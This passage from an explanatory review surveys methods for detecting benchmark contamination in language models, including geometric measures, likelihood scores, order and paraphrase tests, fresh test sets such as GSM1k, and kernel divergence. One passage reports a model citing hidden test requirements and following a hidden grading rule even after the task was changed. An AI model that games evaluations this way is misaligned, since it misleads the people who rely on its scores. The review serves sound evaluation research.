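One comparison by Kulkarni and colleagues shows that results from a single model family can mislead. Earlier researchers had attributed the decline of small Pythia models late in training to low effective rank. Kulkarni and colleagues confirmed that Pythia-14M's rank dropped sharply as its loss rose. But when they trained an OLMo-style model of the same size with smaller batches and less data, its rank also became very low and its loss did not rise.

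These results are about a weight matrix, so they don't carry over directly to RankMe. When Kulkarni and colleagues measured the last token's vectors at the final layer, the effective rank varied little between training settings, and it didn't explain the differences in performance either. They recommend comparing geometric measures only between models with matched training, and using them alongside tests of what the models can do.

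Training data also affects the rank of the representations. *Logic Before Language* (2026) describes new pretraining runs that broadly reproduced the expansion and compression phases. The models trained on formal logic before any ordinary language had the lowest RankMe during compression. An evaluator who compared one of them with a conventionally trained model might attribute the difference in rank to memorization when it came from the early training on logic.

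### Removing the strongest directions

In an experiment that goes beyond correlation, Li and colleagues found that removing the ten highest-variance directions had little effect on the SciQ scores of the six models they tested, including OLMo-2 7B. Pythia-1B scored 0.838 with all its directions, 0.849 without the top ten and 0.225 with only those ten, which is no better than guessing among SciQ's four answer options. It scored 0.318 with only the top 50 directions and 0.835 without them.

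Li and colleagues conclude that researchers should measure the whole eigenvalue spectrum, not only the largest eigenvalues. That is reasonable, but the result also counts against using effective rank as a contamination signal. If recalled answers differ from worked-out ones mainly in low-variance directions, the difference might hardly affect effective rank.

### Post-training changes the geometry again

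After pretraining, developers usually train a model further to make it follow instructions and reason better. Li and colleagues measured RankMe through three such stages in Tülu 3.1 8B, an open model built on Llama 3.1 8B:

| Stage | What the model learns from | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example responses to instructions | Rises |
| Direct preference optimization | Pairs of responses, one preferred to the other | Rises |
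| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | Rewards for answers that a program can check, as in mathematics | Falls |

They suggest that supervised fine-tuning expands the representations because the model is memorizing individual instructions. To test this, they fine-tuned OLMo-2 1B from different pretraining checkpoints on a set of conversations. Starting from later checkpoints gave a lower loss on new conversations from the same source, but the loss on a different set of instructions levelled off or got slightly worse. This shows that longer pretraining can make a fine-tuned model more specialized, but not that the expansion was responsible, because the experiment varied the length of pretraining and not the amount of expansion.

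Compression during reinforcement learning came with a narrower range of solutions. Li and colleagues used *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem is correct. If *c* of *N* sampled attempts are correct, the estimate for one problem is

pass@k = 1 − C(*N* − *c*, *k*) / C(*N*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. A model that solves a problem in only 2 of 512 attempts has a pass@1 of 0.4% but a pass@256 of 75%, so a large *k* gives credit for rare successes. On problems from a mathematics competition, the model did better after reinforcement learning than before it at *k* = 16, but worse at *k* = 256. It had become more reliable on some problems and had lost some of its rarer solutions. A lower effective rank therefore isn't simply a sign of broader ability.

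Tülu is only one model, but other studies have found related differences between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the directions inside a model that accompany repetition and agreeing too readily with the user. Supervised fine-tuning moved those directions substantially, whereas reinforcement learning mostly left them in place and changed how much the model used them. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) similarly reports that supervised fine-tuning created many new internal features and erased others, while reinforcement learning made fewer and milder changes.

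Neither study measured effective rank. A model can preserve directions and still compress them, because effective rank depends on how variance is shared among directions. It falls if the model keeps the same directions but concentrates more of the variance in a few of them.

Effective rank changes with the training stage whether or not the training data contain test items, which complicates contamination checks. Suppose the reasoning version of a chat model scores higher on a mathematics benchmark than the original and has a lower effective rank. Reinforcement learning on either new problems or the benchmark itself could explain both differences. To tell which occurred, an evaluator would need another version of the chat model that had the same kind of training on problems known not to include test items.

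### Which texts models recite

Researchers can also test which texts a fully trained model has memorized. *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* used 1,000 sequences of length 150 from the Pile, a large public collection of training text. The sequences fell into three bands according to how many exact copies the Pile contained. The study gave the beginning of each sequence to four GPT-Neo models, with roughly 0.1, 1.3, 2.7 and 6 billion parameters, and counted the sequence as memorized if the model completed it word for word.

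The relationship with intrinsic dimension depended on how often the text occurred:

| Copies in the Pile | Relationship between dimension and recitation |
|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | All four models recited low-dimensional texts more often |
| 10 to 99 | The same, but weaker, in large models; slightly reversed in small ones |
| 100 to 999 | Almost none |

The study gives part of a website's privacy policy as an example of a low-dimensional text, with a dimension of 2.08. A description of hippos, crocodiles and a lakeside town had a dimension of 9.07. Simple text may take little capacity to store, which would let a model memorize it after a few exposures. With hundreds of copies, models memorize even complicated text. The study suggests that small models show the reverse pattern because they can't compress complicated texts and memorize them instead.

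However, the study counted only exact copies. Privacy policies reuse sentences with small changes, so a passage with three exact copies could have thousands of near-copies. Liu and colleagues found that near-copies can be enough for a model to complete a passage word for word. If low-dimensional texts have more near-copies, the models may have reproduced them more often because they had effectively been trained on them more often. The averages are also rough, since the study divided the texts into 25 groups by dimension, with at most 40 texts in each.

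The dimension in this study describes the text, not the state of the model that memorized it. The study ran each sequence through BERT, a separate, older model, and applied TwoNN to the resulting token vectors, so the privacy policy would have had a dimension of 2.08 even if GPT-Neo had never trained on it. The result may help predict which test items a model is likely to memorize if they leak, but it can't show whether they have leaked.

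This also limits the comparison with image generators. Ross and colleagues linked memorization in those models to low dimension, but they measured the dimension of what the memorizing model itself could produce. BERT's representation of a privacy policy doesn't measure how many variations of that policy GPT-Neo could write.

Low dimension can accompany abstraction in a language model. Zhang and colleagues found that dimension fell in the middle layers of Qwen3-8B as the model solved school mathematics problems. In the same range of layers, a probe was best at recognizing a pattern such as ABBA when the words changed, as from "cat dog dog cat" to "oil pig pig oil". They take low dimension as a sign that the model is representing a rule rather than particular words. An evaluator who assumed that low dimension in those layers meant recitation could therefore mistake abstraction for memorization.

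### Genre and style

Subject matter and style have large effects on a text's dimension. In *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts*, Pedashenko, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025) estimated it for texts from 25 sources, treating each text's tokens as a point cloud. They used persistent homology dimension and vectors from Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google. Scientific and technical sources averaged about 7.5 to 8, news and encyclopedia articles 8 to 9, and essays, forum posts, reviews and fiction 9 to 10.5. The order of the sources was almost the same with two other models.

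Vocabulary seems to explain much of this, while sentence structure mattered much less. Dimension was higher for texts that use many different words and phrases, and lower for texts that repeat words from sentence to sentence. Scientific papers repeat their technical terms, so they tend to have a low dimension even when the ideas are difficult.

Pedashenko and colleagues found that the average dimension of texts can differ by about 2 between genres, without considering what the model had seen. An evaluator could mistake a difference in genre for contamination. Suppose the evaluator compares a medical benchmark built from research abstracts, which the model may have seen, with new health questions from an online forum. If the benchmark's items have an average dimension of 8 and the forum questions average 10, an evaluator who expects memorized text to have a low dimension may suspect contamination,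 though genre could also explain the gap.

Pedashenko and colleagues measured the dimension of the representations of 189 English texts, each in an elementary, an intermediate and an advanced version. The dimension rose with the reading level, even though the subject stayed the same. If an evaluator rewrites a benchmark by replacing its test items with simpler paraphrases, the dimension may therefore fall because of the simpler language alone.

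The effect of changing a text also depends on which model supplies the vectors. When Pedashenko and colleagues shuffled the inner letters of every word, the median dimension rose from 8.69 to 11.17 in Gemma but only from 9.11 to 9.14 in RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. When they replaced a random fifth of the letters with lookalike characters, it rose in Gemma and fell in RoBERTa. TwoNN estimates from RoBERTa also ranked texts differently than other estimators did. These results are a reason for caution about using BERT and TwoNN to describe texts that GPT-Neo memorized.

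### Dimension and predictability

Many contamination checks already use the probability a model assigns to a text, so intrinsic dimension adds to them only if it measures more than how predictable the text is. Pedashenko and colleagues found that the dimension of a text's tokens correlated with the model's total loss on the text, but the correlation almost disappeared once they adjusted for length.

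They also give a mathematical argument that neither quantity determines the other. Doubling the length of every final vector preserves the ratios between distances, so the estimated dimension doesn't change. But it also doubles the scores for all possible next tokens, which makes the model's predictions more confident and lowers their *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty. If token A scores 1 point more than token B, the model gives A about 2.7 times the probability of B. After doubling, the gap is 2 points and A is about 7.4 times as likely.

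This argument rules out a fixed formula linking the two, but they can still be correlated in practice. *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models* represented each text by a single vector and estimated the local dimension among its neighbours. In the middle layers, less predictable texts tended to have a higher dimension, with rank correlations of 0.37 in Pythia, 0.49 in Qwen2.5 and 0.16 in Apertus. The two studies used different point clouds, so their results don't contradict each other. Before using dimension as additional evidence, an evaluator should check whether it still separates the items after accounting for their length and probability.

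### Seen and unseen text in the same model

The same study trained a statistical model to predict the local dimension of each excerpt from 46 features of the text, such as its length and its proportions of nouns and pronouns. At the middle layer, these features accounted for about half of the variation in local dimension in Pythia 6.9B and slightly more in Qwen2.5 7B. A technical phrase about plasma levels of two antibiotics had a dimension of about 44 in Pythia, while "In other news: I've re-discovered my love for Bismuth" had one of about 199.

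Training on a text had no detectable effect on the dimension of Pythia's representations of it. As a check on their method, the researchers compared 2,000 excerpts from the Pile's training split, which Pythia had trained on, with 2,000 from its test split. The two sets had a similar mix of sources. At the middle layer, the average dimension was 108.1 for the training excerpts and 107.8 for the test excerpts, with a standard deviation of about 43 within each set. A classifier given nine dimension scores for each excerpt, from three estimators at three layers, did no better than chance at telling the two sets apart.

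This comparison avoids most of the problems with genre, because both sets came from the same kinds of text. It suggests that ordinary exposure during pretraining has little effect on local dimension, and that a large difference between two sets of test items is more likely to come from how the items were written. It isn't a full test of contamination detection, because the excerpts had at most 100 tokens and Pythia had gone through most of its training data only once or twice, whereas a popular benchmark may appear on hundreds of web pages. Some other geometric measure might also differ between the two sets.

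## Contamination checks that use only a model's outputs

Most contamination checks use only the text a model writes or the probabilities it assigns to text. This makes them easier to run than geometric measures, and some work on commercial models whose internal vectors are private. A geometric detector is worth the extra effort only if it finds contamination that these checks miss or settles cases they leave ambiguous.

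### Searching the training data

The most direct check searches the training data for n-gram overlap with the test items and doesn't use the model. Only this method shows which documents leaked. The results depend on how many consecutive words must match and on how the evaluator treats details such as punctuation. Braun notes that an audit of GPT-3's training data and another of C4, a large collection of web text, used different matching rules, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

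The search requires the training data, and it misses reworded items, such as Yang and colleagues' duck problem. It also misses exposure to an item's source document, which *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) calls derivative contamination. For example, a new question about a drug trial may share no long phrase with the published article, but a model trained on the article can still recall the result.

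Benchmark authors can also mark their files with a *canary*, a random string that appears nowhere else. A model that reproduces the string has almost certainly trained on text that contained it. However, the canary has to be added before the benchmark is published, so this check can't help with benchmarks already published without one.

### Likelihood scores

An evaluator without the training data can check the probability the model assigns to each test item. Training raises the probability of the training texts, so an unusually high probability may be a sign that the model was trained on the item. The simplest score is the *loss*, the average negative log-probability per token, but it is also low for any text that is easy to predict.

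*Min-K%* averages the log-probabilities of only the least likely K% of tokens, because surprising words are where exposure should make the most difference. Suppose a question has ten tokens. Eight have a probability of 0.5, and the other two, a name and a number, have probabilities of 0.01 and 0.02. With K = 20, the score is

(log 0.01 + log 0.02) / 2 = (−4.61 − 3.91) / 2 = −4.26.

If training on the question raises those two probabilities to 0.1 and 0.2, the score rises by 2.30 to −1.96, while the average over all ten tokens rises by only 0.46. But an unseen question without surprising words can score even higher. If its two least likely tokens each have a probability of 0.2, its score is −1.61.

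Several variants try to correct for this. *Min-K%++* compares each token's log-probability with those of the other tokens possible at that position. The *zlib ratio* divides the loss by the text's size after compression with zlib, a common compression program, because repetitive text is easy to predict. *LiRA* compares the model's loss with that of a reference model, much as Morris and colleagues do in their definition of memorization.

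All of these scores need token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. The evaluator also has to choose a threshold for labeling an item as seen, and *PaCoST* (Zhang, Lin and Wan, 2024) argues that no single threshold suits every model and dataset. It adds that a developer may train only on a benchmark's answers, not on its questions. If each answer is one letter, a likelihood score is then based on very little text. Braun reports that these scores do little better than guessing on closely matched sets of seen and unseen text.

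### Completion and quiz prompts

An evaluator can also ask the model for test content directly. In *guided prompting*, which Golchin and Surdeanu devised, the evaluator names the benchmark, gives the model part of an item and asks for the rest, then compares the result with that of a prompt that doesn't name the benchmark. The evaluator needs to know which dataset and which part of it to name. A correct completion can also come from inference instead of memory.

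The *TS-Guessing* test hides a wrong option in a multiple-choice question and prompts the model to fill it in. Wrong options are partly arbitrary, so they are harder to work out than right answers. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) applied the test to Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All three guessed the hidden option correctly much less often on newly generated questions than on existing benchmarks. They still guessed some of the new ones correctly, perhaps because the options followed a pattern, as when 10, 20 and 40 are visible and 30 is hidden.

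Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) avoid most of this ambiguity in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* by not showing the model any part of the item they are looking for. They gave four open base models (models not trained as assistants) a few solved examples and one test question, then let each model keep writing after its answer. Some models wrote out other questions from the same test. The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the question, any options and the reference answer all matched.

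Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 80.1% of GSM8K, a school mathematics test. It copied one HumanEval problem including the misspelling "examble". DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1% of HumanEval and 0.8% of GSM8K. A model that reproduces no test items may still have memorized some. A model can also reproduce items it wasn't trained on. All four models reproduced 13% to 14% of WinoGrande, which consists of paired sentences that differ by one word, so a model given one sentence can often write the other.

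Qin and colleagues then recalculated the scores, marking every leaked item as wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among the four models. This adjustment is harsh, because a model may be able to solve an item it has memorized. ERNIE's GSM8K score fell from 91.2 to 17.2, which almost certainly understates its ability at school arithmetic.

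### The order of the test file

ERNIE also wrote out the HumanEval problems in their published order, which suggests that it had trained on the whole file. Oren and colleagues' order test uses the model's probabilities to find the same kind of evidence. The evaluator joins the questions in their published order, computes the log-probability of the whole text, and then does the same for many random orders.

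If the model has never seen the file, and the published order is arbitrary, the published order is just one more shuffle and is equally likely to take any rank among the others. The p-value is therefore

p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high) / (1 + number of shuffles).

If the published order scores higher than all 99 shuffles, p = 0.01. Every ordering contains the same questions, so their topic, difficulty and style can't cause a false alarm. This gives the order test a firmer basis than likelihood scores, which compare different texts. However, the published order must be arbitrary. If the file is sorted by subject, each question helps predict the next, and even a model that wasn't trained on the file may assign the published order a higher probability.

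The test detects only exposure to the file as a whole. Braun points out that it misses paraphrases, copies in a different format, and items that entered the training data one at a time, for example from separate web pages. It also doesn't measure how much the exposure raised the model's score. Oren and colleagues also released deliberately contaminated models, which later researchers have used to test other detectors.

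### Confidence on original and paraphrased questions

PaCoST, short for Paired Confidence Significance Testing, compares each question with a paraphrase instead of comparing orders. It has three steps:

1. Another language model rewords each question, keeping the correct answer the same.
2. The model under test answers both versions. For each, the evaluator asks it whether its answer is correct and records the probability it gives to "Yes" as its confidence.
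3. A paired t-test checks whether confidence is higher on the originals.

If *d̄* is the average difference in confidence, *s* is the standard deviation of the differences, and *n* is the number of questions, then

*t* = *d̄* / (*s* / √*n*).

Suppose confidence is 0.02 higher on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2. With 400 questions, *t* is 2.0 and p is about 0.02, which PaCoST counts as contamination. The same difference over 100 questions gives a *t* of 1.0 and a p of about 0.16, which is too weak to count. Like the order test, PaCoST tests a whole benchmark and needs no threshold for individual items.

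Zhang and colleagues tested PaCoST by fine-tuning two 7-billion-parameter models on the answers to 1,000 biology questions. The questions came from a benchmark published after both models, so the models couldn't have seen them before. PaCoST flagged the trained questions in the fine-tuned models but didn't flag untrained questions or the original models. Guided prompting missed the contamination, probably because the models had trained only on the answers and couldn't reproduce the questions.

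PaCoST found signs of contamination in almost all of the popular open models and benchmarks it was applied to. Those findings may be right, but a paraphrase can also lower a model's confidence by making a question less clear. PaCoST would miss a model that had trained on many paraphrases of a test and was equally confident on every version.

### GSM1k, a fresh version of GSM8K

None of these checks measures how much a model's score depends on the particular questions in a test. An evaluator can measure this by writing new questions of the same kind and comparing the model's scores on the two sets. This comparison is also the main check for rote pattern-matching, but it works only if the new questions are as hard as the old ones.

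The most careful example is GSM1k, a set of 1,205 problems written to match GSM8K, which OpenAI released in 2021. Zhang, Da and colleagues commissioned it for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). Working without AI, human writers looked at three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones that needed a specified number of steps. Other people solved each problem independently, and the team discarded any problem whose answers disagreed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed all the quality checks. The team then removed 170 of these so that the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K, because models make more mistakes with large numbers.

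The team checked how closely GSM1k matches GSM8K in three ways. People shown four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k picked the odd one out 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. People solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems or 4.36 GSM1k problems in 15 minutes, so GSM1k may be slightly easier. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which were trained only on text from before GSM8K's release, scored about the same on both sets, but this check is weak because they can solve very few of the problems in either.

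Zhang and colleagues tested leading models between April and July 2024. The largest drop in accuracy from GSM8K to GSM1k was 8 percentage points, and almost every size and version of the Phi and Mistral models scored lower on GSM1k. For a model that scores around 80%, sampling error alone can produce a gap of about 3 points between two sets of this size, so it could explain a 2-point gap in a single model but probably not an 8-point one.

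Even models that scored much lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K could solve new problems. Phi-2 dropped 6 points but still solved more than half of GSM1k, about as much as Llama 2 70B, which is more than 25 times its size. Phi-2's GSM8K score was inflated, but most of it reflected ability that carried over to new questions.

The frontier models of the time, including GPT, Claude and Gemini models, had little or no gap. Their developers may have filtered the training data more carefully, or the models may have been good enough at arithmetic to solve new problems whether or not they had seen the old ones. The team leans towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. If the team is right, the absence of a gap shows that a model generalizes to new problems of this kind, but not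 that its training data were clean.

### What a gap can mean

To test whether memorization explained the gaps, Zhang and colleagues measured the log-probability per character that each model gave the GSM8K test questions. Models that gave the questions a higher probability tended to have larger gaps (rank correlation 0.36, p = 0.03). This suggests that some models had partly memorized the test, but the exceptions show that memorization doesn't fully explain the gaps. Mixtral-8x22b gave the questions the lowest probability of any model and its instruction-trained version gave them the highest, yet the two had similar gaps. The Llemma models gave the questions a high probability and had almost no gap, although their developers had found a few GSM8K examples in the training data.

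A model can also overfit to a test without memorizing any of its questions. Developers may train on problems that closely imitate GSM8K, or use GSM8K scores to choose which version of a model to release. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL had one of the largest gaps but gave the test questions a fairly low probability. The team suspects that its reward model, which scored each step of a solution during training, passed on information about how to solve GSM8K problems.

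The third possible cause is imperfect matching. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, warns that GSM1k doesn't rule out every explanation other than contamination. The problem is worse when the new questions come from a later exam and nobody has tried to match them to the old ones. In *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026), a reasoning model solved 58.5% of problems from the 1983 to 2024 editions of the AIME, a school mathematics competition, but only 36.7% of the 30 problems from 2025, which looked like clear evidence of memorization.

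But the model had reached a final answer on only 36.7% of the 2025 problems, compared with 62.0% of the older ones. All its final answers on the 2025 problems were right, so the paper attributes the gap to those problems being harder or less familiar. This doesn't entirely rule out contamination, since a model that remembers an answer may also be more likely to finish. Among the problems it didn't finish, the model had the right answer for 6.6% of the older ones and none of the 2025 ones. The paper takes the 6.6% as a sign of partial memorization.

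Even a perfectly matched fresh test can miss rote pattern-matching. Because GSM1k has the same format as GSM8K, a model that has learned to match the format will do well on both, just as Olmo 3 improved equally on the trained and held-out halves of MuSR. To detect this, an evaluator has to alter the familiar pattern, for example by changing names and numbers or adding an irrelevant clause. *Benchmark Contamination* recommends choosing these changes before testing and reporting scores on the original and altered versions with their margins of error.

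### Altered tests on newer models

GSM1k is now of limited use for new models. Scale AI, which commissioned it, labels its *Math* leaderboard "deprecated" as of January 2025. The company also lists GSM1k files on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets, so later models may have trained on them.

The clearest recent gaps come from programming. Epoch AI describes DeepSWE as a set of 113 programming tasks written from scratch to limit contamination. In October 2026, Lo and Lo released MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or starting code of 89 of these tasks and updates the reference solutions and tests to match. One change requires lower-case filenames. When Qin and colleagues repeated the comparison with two models, both did much worse on the altered tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded in 83.8% of its attempts at the original tasks and 68.0% of its attempts at the altered ones. DeepSeek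 V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%.

These drops are larger than any on GSM1k, but the two results aren't directly comparable. GSM1k contains more of the same kind of arithmetic, whereas a model loses points on MaxxBench if it follows its usual approach when the task has changed. The changes may also have made some tasks harder. Testing a model known to have had no exposure to the original tasks would help separate these explanations.

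Other evidence suggests that Kimi K3.1 Pro had seen test content. Terminal-Bench 4.0 is a set of command-line tasks graded by tests hidden from the model. Qin and colleagues used an automatic judge to find cases where a model mentioned a hidden requirement that it couldn't have learned from the task. Kimi K3.1 Pro did so on 9 of 63 tasks, and its predecessor, Kimi K3, on 1 of 63. When they prompted the models to list their instructions, the counts rose to 34 of 66 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 6 of 66 for Kimi K3.

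In a task that asked for a harmony in the style of Bach, Kimi K3.1 Pro listed the exact range of notes the hidden test allowed for each of the four voices. Music textbooks give similar ranges, so this example alone is less convincing than the difference between the two models. Schaeffer and Räuker, who first reported the behaviour, also found that Kimi K3.1 kept following a hidden rule after they changed the task to contradict it, which general knowledge can't easily explain.

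### Reinforcement learning and worked reasoning

Reasoning models write out long solutions before they answer, and developers usually train them first on worked examples and then by reinforcement learning. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, tested ten contamination detectors on such models. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ordinary problems plus half the questions from six mathematics and science tests, with worked solutions from a stronger model. They held out the other half of the questions. The contaminated model scored 47.2% on average, compared with 38.4% for a model fine-tuned only on the ordinary problems.

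Some detectors worked well before the contaminated model was trained further. LiRA, the best of them, had an average AUC of 89.1%, and the plain loss had 75.5%. Further reinforcement learning on clean problems lowered these to 80.1% and 61.3%. With more of this training, the loss and Min-K% did little better than guessing. Although the contamination had become harder to detect, the model still benefited from it, with an average score of 45.6% compared with 40.5% for a model that had clean data in both stages.

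They traced most of the effect to clipping, a common feature of reinforcement learning that limits how much a single update can change the model. Without it, the AUC of the loss fell by 2.2 points instead of 14.2. According to their analysis, training with clipping raises the model's confidence in its correct answers to unseen questions more than to seen ones, which shrinks the difference that detectors rely on. Further fine-tuning on clean examples, without reinforcement learning, didn't hide the contamination.

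Contamination at the end of training was even harder to detect. Wang and colleagues took four finished reasoning models and fine-tuned them only on the test questions with worked reasoning. The models' average scores rose by 3 to 12 points, with the largest gain in a version of Llama 8B, from 48.4% to 60.1%. Across the four models, average AUC ranged from 52% to 66% for LiRA, 55% to 62% for Min-K%, and 49% to 53% for the zlib ratio. Some results for individual tests are very noisy because each AIME test has only 30 problems.

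The models had become more confident on seen and unseen questions by about the same amount. The researchers suggest that the models learned ways of reasoning that carried over to similar problems, instead of memorizing particular solutions. This makes it harder to decide whether a score is misleading, since part of the gain may be real skill on that kind of problem. Geometric detectors may fail too, because if training changes how a model handles seen and unseen items in the same way, the model's representations of them may not differ much either.

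### Translated test items

Contamination can also cross languages. Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, fine-tuned four small open models on English training data plus various proportions of the MMLU test questions in Arabic, then tested them on the original English questions. All four scored higher as the proportion of Arabic questions increased. Min-K%++, which they applied to the English text, never had an AUC above 50% on MMLU:

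| Model | English MMLU with no Arabic items | English MMLU with all Arabic items | Min-K%++ AUC with all Arabic items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 57.7% | 69.0% | 39.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.2% | 43.1% | 33.8% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 55.3% | 58.1% | 33.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 22.0% | 28.4% | 38.5% |

Another version of TS-Guessing shuffles the answer options, hides a wrong one and checks whether the model gives the hidden option's original position. Chance is 25%. Llama scored 64.5% after training on half of the Arabic questions, but only 45.6% after training on all of them. The other three models scored below chance after training on all the questions.

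The gains may not come entirely from the leaked questions, because models trained on more Arabic questions also had more training overall. Gemma started below the 25% expected from guessing, so some of its improvement may have come from learning to answer in the right format. A fairer comparison would replace the leaked questions with the same number of unrelated Arabic ones.

Abbas and colleagues propose instead measuring the share of questions that a model answers the same way in English, Arabic and French. For Gemma, this share rose from 27% without the Arabic questions to 85% with all of them. But for Mistral, which had the largest gain in score, it rose only from 24% to 31%. A model can also be consistent across languages because it knows the subject or keeps making the same mistake, so Abbas and colleagues present the measure as a diagnostic aid, not proof that a model trained on the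 test.

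## Contamination detectors that read internal states

An evaluator who has a model's weights can look for contamination in its hidden vectors. Strictly geometric detectors use only the distances between vectors, or a dimension calculated from those distances. Most other detectors train a classifier on vectors from labelled examples, so how much their results prove depends on where the labels came from.

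### The kernel divergence score

Choi and colleagues expect further training on a benchmark to move its seen items less than its unseen ones, because the model has already adapted to them. Their method has four steps:

1. Run each item through the model and scale its final-layer vector to length 1.
2. Fine-tune the model on the whole benchmark for one pass.
3. Run the items through the fine-tuned model and collect their vectors again.
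4. Compare the similarity of every pair of items before and after.

The similarity of items *i* and *j* is

Φ_*ij* = exp( −γ ‖*z_i* − *z_j*‖² ),

where *z* is an item's vector and γ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Identical vectors have a similarity of 1, and distant ones have a similarity near 0. If Φ′ is the similarity after fine-tuning, the score is

*S* = −(1/*E*) Σ | Φ_*ij* log( Φ_*ij* / Φ′_*ij* ) |, with *E* = √( Σ Φ_*ij* ).

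The minus sign makes a higher score mean more contamination.

Suppose a benchmark has two items, γ is 1, and fine-tuning increases the squared distance between them from 0.5 to 0.8. Their similarity falls from 0.607 to 0.449. The logarithm of the ratio of the two similarities is 0.3, so the pair contributes 0.607 × 0.3, or 0.182. The pair counts twice, once in each order, while each item's similarity to itself stays at 1 and contributes nothing. *E* is √(1 + 1 + 0.607 + 0.607), or 1.79, and the score is −0.364/1.79, or −0.20. If the squared distance had risen only to 0.55, the score would have been −0.03, which suggests more contamination. Pairs that start close together count for more. With a starting squared distance of 2, the same increase of 0.3 would have contributed 0.04 instead of 0.182.

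To test the score, Choi and colleagues mixed seen and unseen texts in 21 proportions, from none seen to all seen. They used three labelled collections and a version of Mistral 7B, and calculated the rank correlation between the score and the share of seen texts:

| Method | WikiMIA | BookMIA | ArxivTection | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel divergence score | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.975 | 0.990 |
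| Perplexity (the exponential of the loss) | 0.933 | 0.964 | 1.000 | 0.966 |
| Min-K% | 0.893 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.964 |
| zlib ratio | 0.968 | −1.000 | 0.997 | 0.322 |

The kernel score has the best average, but its lead over perplexity is small, and perplexity did better on ArxivTection.

A weak measure can also produce a correlation near 1. Suppose seen texts average 0.51 on some measure and unseen ones average 0.49. As the share of seen texts in a mixture grows, the mixture's average rises steadily from 0.49 to 0.51. With enough texts, the correlation between that share and the average is almost perfect, even if the measure is nearly useless for telling whether any one text was seen. The test therefore shows that the two groups differ consistently, but not by how much.

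Dates could cause that difference, because the unseen texts in such collections are usually newer. Choi and colleagues checked this with texts from six parts of the Pile, treating its training split as seen and its validation split as unseen. The correlation averaged 0.944, ranging from 0.891 for Wikipedia to 1.000 for company emails and for StackExchange, a question-and-answer site. These results are better evidence because both splits come from the same sources.

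The kernel score depends mainly on how the vectors change during fine-tuning. When Choi and colleagues left out the fine-tuning and used only the original similarities, the correlation on WikiMIA fell from 0.999 to 0.683. The score's results need not conflict with the finding that the local dimension of Pythia's vectors was the same for the Pile's training and test texts, because that comparison used one fixed model.

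The score also varies with the model and the training settings. On WikiMIA, the rank correlation was 0.982 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.892 for Phi-3-small. The choice of similarity function made almost no difference, but fine-tuning for four passes instead of one reduced the linear correlation from 0.993 to 0.643. The method is quick to run for anyone who has the weights. On one H200 GPU, fine-tuning took 39 seconds for 700 WikiMIA texts and about nine minutes for 4,000 book excerpts, and scoring took less than two milliseconds.

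### A ranking that follows benchmark size

Choi and colleagues then applied the score to 11 real benchmarks in 13 models and ranked the benchmarks within each model. The table gives the average ranks, with 1 as the most contaminated, next to the number of items in each benchmark:

| Benchmark | Items | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.8 |
| MMLU high-school psychology | 544 | 2.7 |
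| OpenBookQA | 500 | 3.5 |
| MMLU professional psychology | 798 | 4.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 4.8 |
| MMLU professional law | 1,101 | 5.1 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 6.5 |
| PIQA | 3,084 | 8.4 |
| BoolQ | 3,270 | 8.9 |
| MNLI | 9,815 | 9.6 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 10.0 |

Apart from OpenBookQA, the benchmarks are in order of size. The formula may explain this, because a benchmark of *n* items has about *n*² pairs, while *E* grows only about as fast as *n*. The total change divided by *E* therefore grows with *n* even if a typical pair changes by the same amount, so larger benchmarks get lower scores. One pass over a larger benchmark also involves more training steps. HellaSwag may therefore look clean only because it is the largest.

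The experiments with known proportions avoided this problem by keeping the number of texts fixed. An evaluator could likewise draw samples of equal size from each benchmark, but the benchmarks would still differ in subject and format, which could also affect how much fine-tuning changes the internal representations of their items.

### Local dimension after fine-tuning

*Less is More* also compares a model before and after further training, but measures local dimension instead of similarity. The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa on 10,000 examples from MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations between people on several topics. They estimated the local dimension of tokens from held-out MultiWOZ conversations in the original and fine-tuned models. The average was 1.19 standard deviations lower in the fine-tuned model. The difference was only 0.1 on Wikipedia, which was in RoBERTa's pretraining data,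 and 0.08 on Reddit comments from 2022, which were not.

The change was about the same on the training, validation and test splits, as in the paper's emotion experiment, so it shows that the model is familiar with that kind of text, not that it has seen a particular item. *Less is More* suggests that such shifts can reveal overlap between a model's fine-tuning data and a test set. But a developer who trained only on a benchmark's official training split, as is normal, would probably produce the same fall as one who trained on the test set.

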